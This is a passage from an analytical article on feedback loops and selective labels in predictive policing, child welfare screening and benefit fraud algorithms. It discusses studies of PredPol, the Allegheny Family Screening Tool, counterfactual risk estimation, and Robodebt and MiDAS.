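The theorem describes only the limit, though, and the ratio of A's records to B's can take a very long time to approach it. In this basic urn, the ratio shrinks roughly in proportion to $N_B^{-1/11}$, where $N_B$ is the number of records from B, so $N_B$ has to grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio halves. For an officer who makes one visit a day and starts with ten records from each area, this would take several centuries. The ratio shrinks much faster if the crime rates differ more, or if old records expire, as they do in PredPol's moving window of data.

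When Ensign and colleagues applied the urn to Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, they let balls expire, removing each with a probability of 1 percent per day. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents (609) to the runner-up (379) and to an area picked at random (7). Estimated drug use differed far less than the recorded counts, at 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 incidents a day. They ran each comparison 1,000 times over 1,000 simulated days. The last column of the table shows the long-run share their formula gives for the Oakland rates when reported and discovered incidents have equal weight.

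| Busiest area compared with | Correct share of patrols | Discovered incidents only | Reported and discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 56.7% | 100% | about 60% |
| Random area | 61.0% | 100% | about 66% |

Residents' reports help because they come from both areas, wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues correctly stress that reports cannot remove the error entirely, but reports do remove most of it in the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, where the same formula gives A 46.4 percent of patrols instead of none.

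PredPol's own algorithm gave less consistent results than the urn model. Across 300 simulated one-year runs, its split of patrols between the areas varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct share. The algorithm also seemed to remain susceptible to the feedback loop when the data included many reports from residents.

### Throwing away some of the evidence

Ensign and colleagues' correction changes the data, not the algorithm. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new incident to the urn only if that ball is the other colour. If $x$ is the share of red balls, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day becomes $x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x)$, and the chance of adding a black one becomes $(1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$. Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, which cancels from their ratio, so new records arrive in the proportion $\lambda_A$ to $\lambda_B$ however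 the officer divides the time.

For example, suppose 90 percent of patrols go to area A and the rest to area B, although both have a crime rate of 10 percent. In 100 days the officer finds about nine crimes in A and one in B. The correction drops nine-tenths of the incidents from A and one-tenth of those from B, which leaves an average of 0.9 from each. Survey statisticians do something similar when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample. The drawback is that the correction withholds more than four-fifths of the discovered incidents in this example from the model.

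Reported incidents don't need the correction, because in the model they don't depend on patrols. With the correction, the urn settled at the correct shares for Oakland, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around those shares but were still very noisy. A police department could apply the correction without access to the vendor's code, but it would have to record which incidents its officers discovered and how often they patrolled each area.

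This analysis assumes that officers who visit an area find crime at its true rate and that residents report it at its true rate. If officers in one neighbourhood write up offences that they would ignore in another, the correction removes the effect of the number of visits but not the effect of the officers' choices. The model would then settle on a ratio that reflects recording habits. Ensign and colleagues call this assumption one of their most crucial and acknowledge that their solution might stop working without it.

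Residents' reports have the same weakness. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using each district's actual rate of reporting. The simulation included no feedback from patrols, yet models that learned only from victims' reports predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

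Semsar and colleagues tested whether the loop occurs only with predictive software. They simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, using crimes the city recorded in 2019, and compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot spots policing, in which officers go wherever past crimes cluster on a map. Each officer in a neighbourhood had an even chance of detecting a given crime there, so $k$ officers detected it with probability $1 - 0.5^k$. Both methods produced feedback. Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol was the most accurate in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods.

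They also conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster than that of hot spots policing, so the comparison might turn out differently over several years. Their detailed results are more mixed. In five of the eight settings, the racial gap in police presence grew fastest under a hot spots map based on one month of data. In some settings patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods, the reverse of the Oakland result. A department that goes back from prediction software to maps of recent crime may still have a feedback loop.

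### What happened in Los Angeles

The best field evidence on PredPol's method comes from a study by Mohler and colleagues, two of whom co-founded the company while three others sat on its advisory board. The study's design was nevertheless strong. In three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department, between November 2011 and January 2013, the algorithm and a crime analyst each drew up a patrol map every day, and a random number determined which map officers received. The maps looked identical, and officers did not know there were two kinds.

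The researchers also ran silent tests, which checked the accuracy of maps that no officer had seen. Patrols can distort a check in either direction, because officers may deter a crime that the map correctly predicted or discover one that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. In the Southwest division, the algorithm's boxes captured 4.7 percent of the target crimes and the analyst's captured 2.1 percent. Random boxes would have captured about 1 percent. The algorithm was also more accurate than the analyst in two police divisions in Kent, England.

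When officers did patrol the algorithm's boxes in Southwest, the figure fell from 4.7 to 3.9 percent. Mohler and colleagues interpret this as deterrence, which would make the forecast partly self-defeating, as the warnings in Wisconsin were meant to be. But the fall was from 46 crimes to 38, out of just under a thousand in each case, and a difference that small could easily be chance. There is no sign of the opposite effect, in which patrols discover more crime in the boxes. That effect would probably be small here, because the trial covered burglary and vehicle crime, which the police mostly learn about from victims.

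The main result, a 7.4 percent drop in crime, has weaker support than the accuracy results. Mohler and colleagues estimated it by relating the number of crimes each day to the minutes that officers spent in the boxes. They randomized the type of map but not the minutes. Officers visited the boxes in their spare time, and they have less of it on days with a lot of crime, so days with more patrol minutes would have less crime even if patrols deterred nobody. In a later paper, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) also say that the estimates are too imprecise to show a larger drop under the algorithm than under the analysts, whose maps were associated with a drop of 3.5 percent.

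That paper examines arrests during the same trials. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts' boxes: 61 against 33 in Foothill, 57 against 34 in North Hollywood after an adjustment for the number of days, and 208 against 102 in Southwest. They spent similar amounts of time in both kinds of box, so extra patrolling does not obviously explain the difference. Recorded crime was also higher in the algorithm's boxes, and arrests per crime were about the same or lower. Arrests across each division did not rise significantly on the algorithm's days. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analysts' days.

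Brantingham and colleagues note that they compared the algorithm with human analysts, so a bias common to both would not show up. They say nothing about whether the arrests were fair in the first place. The software learned from reported crimes, not arrests, and they write that pessimism may be warranted if a department uses data on arrests or discretionary offences instead. Lum and Isaac's simulation concerned discretionary offences, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

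In Southwest, 97 percent of the algorithm's boxes reappeared in the same place the next day, and 62 percent were still there after 30 days, compared with 27 and 3 percent for the analyst's. Officers did return to the same blocks repeatedly. But a formula whose background rate is based on a year of data would keep producing boxes in the same places even if patrols had no effect on the records, and that would be right if crime stayed in those places.

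Runaway feedback has been shown only in urn models and simulated cities. The Los Angeles trials did not test for it or find it. They lasted five to eight months in each division, which is short compared with a one-year data window, and they alternated at random between two kinds of map, which would have weakened any loop that formed. To test for a loop, researchers would need years of patrol locations and a record of whether an officer discovered each incident. Such data are scarce. When The Markup asked 38 American police departments that had used PredPol for records of when officers patrolled the predicted locations, only two supplied any, and only one of those sent more than a day's worth.

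### An accuracy check in New Jersey

That department was in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the crimes that people later reported to police. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate of less than half a percent. The rate for burglary was 0.1 percent.

This figure can't be compared directly with the 4.7 percent in Los Angeles, because the two measure different things. Mohler and colleagues counted the share of crimes that fell inside a box, and The Markup counted the share of boxes that contained a crime. In the Southwest silent test, 46 crimes fell in roughly 4,700 boxes, so by The Markup's measure the algorithm's success rate there was about 1 percent. Plainfield received around 80 predictions a day and never had more than 22 reported crimes in one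 day, so most of its predictions had to fail. A method can beat human analysts at ranking city blocks and still almost always send officers to places where no crime occurs. Ratcliffe (2020) reported a randomised trial in Philadelphia that also faced the difficulty of estimating and preventing crime in such small areas.

Plainfield's officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols. The records show visits to just 129 predicted locations, which the officials attributed to coincidence. That makes the accuracy check cleaner, because patrols could hardly have deterred the predicted crimes. But Plainfield provides no evidence about feedback, because a forecast that officers ignore does not change where they find crime.

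### What police forces use now

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-management product. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the crime-prediction code. It had, however, acquired HunchLab, a competing prediction product, in 2018.

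Interest in the idea has continued after the company closed. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, still describes forecasting places as promising, though it calls the results so far mixed. Other American units try to predict people. In September 2026 the technology site Techdirt relayed a 404 Media report that the US Border Patrol analyses Americans' financial activity and passes the results to local police, who then stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime.

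The campaign group Amnesty International UK found in February 2025 that at least 33 British police forces had used predictive or profiling systems, including 32 that had used geographic ones. The count covers any force that has ever used such tools, so fewer may use them today. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives West Midlands Police's knife crime model as a deployed example, and warns that arrests are an especially poor proxy for offences that officers discover through stop and search. Knife carrying is largely an offence of this kind, so a model that learned from such searches would be much closer to the conditions of the Oakland simulation than the Los Angeles burglary forecasts were.

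## Child welfare: predicting the agency's own decisions

Child protection agencies have less independent evidence to check a model against than the police, who can count the burglaries that residents report. The best-known American child welfare risk model predicts whether an agency will later remove a child from home, a decision the agency makes after acting on the model's score.

### How the Allegheny tool works

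Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to investigate the family. State law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, so the tool is for the other calls. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018), who include developers of the tool, argue that screeners need help because they can't systematically use the records on every adult and child involved.

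The first version drew on those records for everyone connected with a call. Its inputs were demographic details, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice history and behavioural health (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). One of its two models estimated the chance that somebody would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it investigated (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*).

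The tool converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of the children in a reference dataset. In the first version, the screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child on the call. If a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, although a supervisor could cancel it. A second version, introduced in November 2018, dropped the data on benefits and added birth records.

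### Removal as a proxy

The label for the foster care model is the county's own decision to remove a child, so undiscovered abuse counts as a good outcome and an unnecessary removal counts as a correct prediction of danger. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied a similar tool in Colorado and explained that its designers accepted this kind of label because, although agencies have some discretion over removals, their records contain few firmer signs of severe concern. *AI Mismatches* (2025) adds that foster care serves as a proxy for long-term maltreatment, whereas hotline staff are mainly trying to judge whether the child is safe now.

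The designers still had many choices to make once the prediction target was set. Gerchick and colleagues audited the tool for the American Civil Liberties Union in *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), using the county's data and model weights. They imagine a call about a five-year-old who scores 5 and whose siblings score 10 and 18. Because the county uses the highest score in the household, the family counts as high-risk. Under this rule, 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households would have been labeled high-risk. Individual children's scores differed much less by race, except at the two ends of the scale.

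They also refitted the model without data on juvenile probation. Its accuracy, measured as the chance that it ranked a removed child above one who stayed at home, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. But the share of families with a probation record who were labelled high-risk fell by more than 10 percent. Accuracy was almost the same either way, so it cannot have settled whether the county should use the data.

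### Predictions that come true and predictions that seem false

Suppose the county receives calls about two groups of 1,000 families each, and the groups are equally dangerous to their children. Investigators remove a child from 10 percent of the homes they visit in either group. If high scores lead the county to visit 70 percent of the first group and low scores lead it to visit 30 percent of the second, it will remove children from 70 homes in the first group and 30 in the second. A model fitted to all 2,000 families would estimate that the first group is more than twice as dangerous. Comparing crime counts across areas without accounting for how heavily police patrol each one is much the same error.

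The Allegheny developers avoided this version of the problem by fitting the foster care model only to investigated cases, where the rate in the example is 10 percent for both groups. The score can still affect the label if someone who knows the score judges the same home more harshly, which would change the 10 percent rate.

An agency's decision to investigate a family can affect the family's later scores even if the model is never retrained. In the Colorado model, most of the predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with child protection. An investigation adds to that history, so an unnecessary visit this year could raise the family's score the next time someone reports them. The ACLU audit raises a related objection to inputs such as whether a parent has ever been in the county jail, because nothing the family does can remove them.

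Intervention can also prevent the predicted outcome. If an investigator arranges drug treatment for a parent and nobody reports the family again, the prediction of another report is recorded as an error even though it was useful, as successful dropout warnings were in Wisconsin. A model retrained on such cases would rate similar families as safe.

### Predicting what would happen without an investigation

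Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose to predict what would happen if the agency did nothing. An invented example with 1,000 families of each of two types shows the difference:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported again if not investigated | 40% | 20% |
| Reported again if investigated | 10% | 5% |
| Share that the county investigates | 80% | 10% |
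| Reported again overall | 16% | 18.5% |

An ordinary model learns the bottom row and ranks type B as slightly riskier. If the county then moved its investigations from A to B, repeat reports about type A would rise towards 40 percent. A counterfactual model learns only from the families that the county did not investigate. There are 200 of these in type A, with 80 repeat reports, and 900 in type B, with 180. It therefore estimates the risks correctly at 40 and 20 percent. (The first Allegheny model for repeat reports already estimated roughly this quantity, since it concerned calls that the county had not investigated.)

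The usual accuracy test would still favour the wrong model. The counterfactual model predicts 40 percent for type A, the records contain 16 percent, and it seems to exaggerate. Coston and colleagues therefore estimate the average risk without investigation using both investigated and uninvestigated cases:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{s}_0(X_i)+\frac{1-T_i}{1-\hat{\pi}(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat{s}_0(X_i)\big)\right]$$

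Here $\hat{s}_0(X_i)$ is the predicted risk for family $i$ without an investigation, $Y_i$ is 1 if somebody reported the family again, $T_i$ is 1 if the county investigated, and $\hat{\pi}(X_i)$ is the estimated probability that the county would investigate such a family. The second term corrects the prediction using uninvestigated families, each of which also represents similar families that the county investigated.

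Suppose the model wrongly predicts 30 percent for type A. The average error among the 200 uninvestigated families is 10 points. Each of these families has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, so together they represent all 1,000. The correction adds 10 points, which raises the prediction to the correct 40 percent. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the risk model or the model of who gets investigated is right.

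It also needs the stronger assumption that the data include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the later outcome. If screeners skipped type A families only when the caller sounded unsure, and those families really were safer, then 40 percent would be too low for the rest. No test on the data can rule this out. Coston and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for the hotline because their data contain most of the information screeners use.

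They first tried the method on 100,000 invented cases in which they knew both possible outcomes. The ordinary test scored the worse model higher, while theirs came closest to the truth. They then used more than 30,000 calls from Allegheny County to predict whether another report would follow within six months. The ordinary test again scored the ordinary model higher, and their test scored the counterfactual model higher. If the county had investigated the half of calls that the ordinary model rated riskiest, it would have missed nearly half of the children it later placed in foster care. With the counterfactual model, it would have investigated calls about 73 percent of them. This foster care comparison assumes that the county removed the right children, but the results from the invented cases do not depend on that assumption.

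Counterfactual prediction accounts for harm that the agency prevented, but doesn't solve the problem that predicting a child's removal can make it more likely. The county removes children only after an investigation, so uninvestigated cases can't provide the missing data on removals. Coston and colleagues had to predict repeat reports instead.

### How closely staff follow the score

A self-confirming loop requires people to act on the scores. In Allegheny County, a technical fault showed what screeners did when some of the scores were wrong. From the tool's launch until late 2017, database queries sometimes returned zeros for inputs that should have been positive. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

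Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Of the referrals they visited, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Screeners had probably seen the correct information elsewhere, since they could still look up the original records and had learned to do the job without a score.

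Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57 percent of those the tool had marked by mistake. Most errors in the scores were small, and some of the families marked by mistake may have been just below the cutoff, so the 57 percent doesn't show that staff deferred to the tool in the other cases.

The tool did change decisions. Before the launch, screeners investigated 58 percent of cases that would have met the mandatory cutoff, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. Full obedience would have raised the figure to 100, so the tool moved practice by 13 of a possible 42 points, or a little under a third of the way. (The fault hid some of the mandatory marks, so the effect of a correctly displayed mark may have been larger.)

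Cheng and colleagues looked at the same question by race, using calls from August 2016 to May 2018 on which staff had discretion. They compared the county's actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more:

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
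| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Cheng and colleagues chose a cutoff of 15 because it would lead to about as many investigations as the county actually carried out, though it gives a larger gap than almost any other cutoff between 10 and 20. Staff using the tool had a smaller gap than the tool alone at every cutoff the researchers tried. The researchers also interviewed and observed 13 staff members in 2021, and found that workers weighed the whole report and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes one worker who saw no relevance in a prison term from ten years earlier.

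Supervisors in Allegheny often cancelled investigations marked as mandatory, though the two studies differ on how often. Cheng and colleagues put the rate at 21 percent of children, while the figures from De-Arteaga and colleagues imply 34 percent of cases. The studies cover different periods and exclude different calls.

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found even less effect in Douglas County, Colorado. They transcribed 41 recorded meetings at which teams discussed 207 reports. Randomly chosen teams could see a score, which they looked at only after forming a view. If the score matched their view, they moved on. If it was in the middle of the range, they tended to ignore it, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". If it contradicted their view, they usually found a reason to discount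 it, often that the model gave too much weight to the past.

Decisions were not significantly associated with scores, and only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a team had closed a sexual abuse report, but a score of 20 led it to alert colleagues who were already reviewing an open one. Both changes increased scrutiny. The tool was new, and the workers knew researchers were recording them, so the study can't show what happens after years of use.

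As senior workers leave, an agency could come to follow its model more closely even if its rules stay the same. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of hotline screening, reports that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made screening decisions before the agency had the tool.

When staff discount the scores, the model has less effect on the data, so repeated retraining is more likely to settle on a stable model. But the staff's own errors remain in the labels. Even if a county's screeners ignored the tool completely, which would eliminate this feedback loop, a model trained on the county's removals would still learn any prejudices its investigators had.

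### Has anyone measured the loop?

According to the ACLU audit, the tool influences the removals used as "ground truth" to judge its accuracy, which creates a feedback loop. The auditors infer this from how the tool works and do not estimate the size of the effect.

Neither of the first two versions learned from its own effects. The developers trained the first version on calls from April 2010 to July 2014, and the outcome was removal within two years. The last of those two-year periods ended in July 2016, a month before the launch. They also built the second version from calls made in 2010 to 2014, so no score can have influenced the labels for either version. The feedback loop could still have distorted checks of accuracy against later removals, and it could have affected the training of the third version, which the county was using by 2023.

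There is better evidence that scores can change removals. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised evaluation with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors could see a risk score beside the usual records, the county placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, while placements of other children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell. The rise in placements would make high scores correct more often if the model predicted foster care, but the fall in reports would make them look wrong if it predicted repeat reports. The first Allegheny tool combined both targets in the single number it displayed.

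A prediction that causes its own outcome is not necessarily a mistake. The extra placements may have protected children who were in danger, and the fall in later reports is consistent with that. But placement figures alone would look just as good if the children had been safe at home.

Rittenhouse (2026), whose co-authors include developers of the Allegheny County tool, found that introducing it narrowed the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals. This also suggests that the tool affects its own label, though in a direction critics did not expect. Using data from 121 counties in eight states, Eiermann (2024) found that adopting such tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1 percent. A strong self-confirming loop would more likely have raised it. But the agency also decides whether maltreatment is confirmed, so the fall could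 mean less maltreatment or fewer findings of it.

None of these studies measures the whole feedback loop. Researchers have measured the effect of scores on decisions several times, and on removals at least in Northampton, but the effect on the next model is still an inference. To measure it, they would have to retrain a model on removals from after its launch and compare it with one trained only on earlier removals, while accounting for other changes in the county.

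### Hospital records as an outside check

Grimon and Mills avoided relying on the agency's own decisions by using hospital records from across Colorado. Their randomised trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of the state's largest counties and included 4,681 children. For the treatment half of the trial, staff could consult a score that predicted removal within two years; they saw no score for the control group. Families who were reported again kept their original assignment. Staff wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the discussions where they could see it.

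Even in the control group, where nobody saw the scores, children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds that researchers associate with maltreatment. This is the best answer to the charge that such a model predicts only what the agency will do, because it shows that the removal label contains some information about harm.

Access to the tool also seems to have helped children. An index of six types of hospital visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations ($p = 0.046$), and admissions for injuries fell by 21 percent ($p = 0.068$). Both p-values are close to the usual 0.05 threshold, and Grimon and Mills had specified the six types in advance but not how to combine them. Still, the estimates for all six types point towards less harm.

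Staff achieved this without investigating more families overall or more families with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that, with the score, they didn't have to piece together a family's history and could concentrate on what had changed. The researchers also estimate that staff with the tool did better than automatic decisions based on the score would have.

The trial found no effect on removals, but because the agency removed only about 2 percent of the children, the trial had roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting even a 15 percent change. Investigators had no access to the tool, so the score could affect removals mainly through the choice of which families to visit, which should weaken a self-confirming loop.

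The results on race are encouraging but are based on only 170 Black children. In the control group, the investigation rate for Black children with below-median scores was 60 percentage points higher than for other children with similar scores. With the tool, the two rates were about the same.

### Where the tools stand in 2026

The federal government now promotes these models. FREOPP, an American think tank, cites a 2026 issue brief from the Administration for Children and Families on using predictive risk models to improve child safety. The same agency announced $6 million in competitive grants for demonstrations this year, according to *Predictive analytics in child welfare* by CAI, a technology company with an interest in the market. The ACLU audit reports that child welfare agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools by 2021.

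Opponents object to the models' racial effects and secrecy as well as their accuracy. In *The machine has labeled you as high-risk* (2023), the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform called the Allegheny tool "computerized racial profiling" and drew attention to the US Justice Department's interest in it. The evidence on race is mixed. Following the tool alone would have widened the racial gap in Allegheny County, but the studies of staff using scores have found narrower gaps or no sign of wider ones. Better average outcomes do not resolve the complaint about secrecy. An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that Allegheny families and their lawyers could not learn the families' scores, so parents could not know whether a score had influenced the decision to investigate.

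## Benefit fraud: learning only from the claims that were investigated

Grimon and Mills could check a child welfare model against hospital records, because an injured child may reach a hospital even if the agency never visited the family. Benefit fraud usually leaves no such independent record. If an office pays a claim without checking it, nobody may ever find out whether it was fraudulent. Fraud data therefore have selective labels, a problem that the basic theory of performative prediction leaves out.

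### How a wrong guess survives

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims of type A and 1,000 of type B every year, and that 10 percent of A and 12 percent of B are fraudulent. Its first model, trained on a small and unrepresentative batch of early checks, estimates the rates at 10 percent for A and 4 percent for B. The office can check only 200 claims, so it checks 200 of type A and finds about 20 frauds. When it retrains the model, the estimate for A stays at 10 percent, and the estimate for B stays at 4 percent because no new B claims were checked. The estimates match every result the office has seen, but 200 checks chosen at random from all the claims would have found about 22 frauds.

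If the first model had instead put type B at 20 percent, the office would have checked type B claims, found fraud in 12 percent of them and lowered the estimate. When a model learns only from flagged claims, its overestimates get corrected but its underestimates don't. This feedback loop is milder than the runaway urn in policing, because the office divides the number of frauds it finds by the number of checks it makes, so extra checks on type A don't by themselves raise the estimated fraud rate for A. As in child welfare, the office loses that protection if it counts unchecked claims as honest, or if staff treat a flag as evidence of guilt.

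### Refusing people who would have repaid

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, published in October, add this problem to the theory of performative prediction. In their setting the decision-maker sees the characteristics $X$ of every person, computes a score $f_\theta(X)$, and sees the outcome $Y$ only if $O = 1$, where

$$O = \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(X) \ge \tau\}$$

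The outcome is observed only if the score reaches a fixed threshold $\tau$, with no random selection. The paper's main application is lending, where an applicant with a high score gets a loan and the bank then learns whether that person repays. In fraud control, a high score leads to a check instead, but the agency likewise learns the outcome only for claims that reach the threshold.

They prove that a single round of retraining on the observed cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the set of allowed models permits. The proof uses a tiny population in which nine applicants in ten have the characteristic $x = -1$, the tenth has $x = 1$, and all would repay. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and a maximum $B$. It gives each applicant the score $\theta x$, which translates into a repayment probability of $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, and the bank lends if the score is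 at least zero.

Raising $\theta$ improves the prediction for one applicant in ten and worsens it for the other nine, so the best value is 0. But if the bank starts with any value above 0, the majority get negative scores and no loans. The bank sees only the minority, who all repay, and on their records a higher $\theta$ always fits better. Retraining therefore goes straight to $B$. With $B = 3$, the average penalties (the usual logarithmic ones for yes-or-no outcomes) are:

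| Model | Penalty on everyone | Penalty on the cases the bank sees |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta = 0$ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| $\theta = 3$ | 2.75 | 0.05 |

The error the bank can see falls almost to zero while the real error quadruples. Nobody in the population has reacted to the model, so the failure is due entirely to what the bank can't see.

The example is deliberately extreme. Even the right model gives everyone a 50 percent chance of repaying when the true figure is 100 percent, because its one parameter can't raise all scores together. A model that could do so might have let the majority back in. The result shows that retraining on observed cases can fail, but not how likely that failure is in practice.

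### Assuming the worst about unseen cases

The remedy that Valdrighi and colleagues propose is to penalise the model for what might be true of the people it doesn't observe. Suppose the agency can say that the probability of $Y = 1$ for a person with characteristics $x$ lies somewhere between $l$ and $u$. The average penalty for that person is a straight line in the probability, so it is highest at one of the two limits. They replace the penalty for unobserved cases with a smooth version of this worst case:

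$$\bar\ell(x,\theta) = \ell(x,0,\theta) + \log\left(e^{\,l\,\Delta} + e^{\,u\,\Delta}\right)$$

Here $\ell(x,0,\theta)$ is the penalty if the outcome is 0, and $\Delta$ is how much larger the penalty would be if the outcome were 1. The logarithm is at least the larger of $l\Delta$ and $u\Delta$ and exceeds it by at most 0.69, so the formula never understates the average penalty. Observed cases keep their ordinary penalty.

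If the agency knows nothing, the limits are 0 and 1, and the penalty for an unseen person is lowest when the model predicts one half. The remedy therefore keeps the model from making confident predictions about unseen people. In the lending example, it would move $\theta$ to about 0.105, compared with the correct value of 0 and the naive estimate of 3. But $\theta = 0.105$ still gives the majority a score just below zero, so the bank would still refuse nine applicants in ten. When most people are near the threshold, a model can be very close to the right one and still make the opposite decision about most of them.

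The guarantee concerns closeness. Let $G(\phi)$ be the model that retraining would produce after model $\phi$ if the agency could see every outcome, and $\bar G(\phi)$ the model that the worst-case method produces. For a standard logistic model, whose score is a weighted sum of the characteristics,

$$\|G(\phi) - \bar G(\phi)\| \;\le\; \frac{R}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1-O)\,(u-l)\big]$$

where $R$ limits the size of anyone's characteristics and $\gamma$ is again the strong convexity of the penalty. The expectation is the share of people the agency can't observe, multiplied by the average width of its limits for them. If it can't see 80 percent of cases and its limits are 10 points apart, the expectation is 0.08.

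These gaps could accumulate over many rounds. When full retraining shrinks distances by a factor $\eta = \varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ below 1 each round, the worst-case method ends up within $\kappa/(1-\eta)$ of the stable model, where $\kappa$ is the largest one-round gap. Valdrighi and colleagues prove only that the method stays within this distance, not that it settles on one model. The bound can also be too large to be useful. In the lending example with $B = 3$, the one-round bound is about 20, although no two allowed models are more than 3 apart.

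An agency can narrow the limits if similar people have similar outcomes. Suppose the probability of the outcome changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference in characteristics. If a well-observed group has a 20 percent rate, a person one unit away must have a probability between 5 and 35 percent. As successive models accept different people, the agency observes outcomes across a wider range of characteristics, and the limits narrow. The main version of this argument assumes that using the model doesn't change the outcome rate among people with given characteristics.

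The researchers tested the method on a simulated lender built from American credit score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Each prediction raised or lowered people's credit scores, so the population responded to the model. The average width of the limits fell to about 0.08, and the worst-case method came closer than any other method tested to the model a lender with full information would reach. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as one that learned only from accepted applicants.

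A doubly robust estimator, the type of method Coston and colleagues applied to child welfare calls, failed badly in the same test. Valdrighi and colleagues suggest that strict thresholds may violate its assumptions. That seems likely, because the estimator has no observed cases to reweight below a strict threshold.

The remedy's weak point is the constant of 0.15, which an agency can't work out from the cases its threshold selected. In one experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants whom the simulated lender accepted at random. The results aren't very sensitive to the exact figure. With a constant 50 percent too high, the distance from the stable model rose from 0.212 to 0.282, and with one 50 percent too low, it fell to 0.159, although the guarantee no longer holds in that case. The final error was 0.336 every time. Nobody knows whether an error in the constant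 would matter as little for benefit claims.

### Fixed rules in Australia and Michigan

Public discussion of benefit algorithms tends to group all the failures together. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), the transcript of a UK Parliament hearing, Neil Couling, the official in charge of fraud at DWP, said that the Australians, the Dutch and the Spanish had got into "a bit of a mess". The Australian and Dutch cases had different causes, which can be distinguished by asking what would have prevented the errors. If the training data would have been sound had the agency never used an earlier version of the model, the cause is a feedback loop. If the data would have been distorted anyway, the cause is biased data. If the errors would have occurred even with perfect data, the cause is a wrong rule.

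Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran in its main form from 2016 to 2019, is a clear case of a wrong rule. It spread people's annual income from tax records evenly across the year, then compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and claim benefits, truthfully reporting no income. The scheme would average those earnings to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If that person couldn't produce old payslips, the government demanded money back. It unlawfully raised at least A$1.7 billion of debts against more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

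Michigan's MiDAS system made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits between 2013 and 2015. It spread a worker's quarterly earnings across all the weeks of the quarter and could automatically classify the resulting mismatch as fraud. It could also find people guilty by default if they didn't answer its questionnaire in time. When the state later reviewed about 22,000 decisions made without human involvement, it reversed 93 percent of them.

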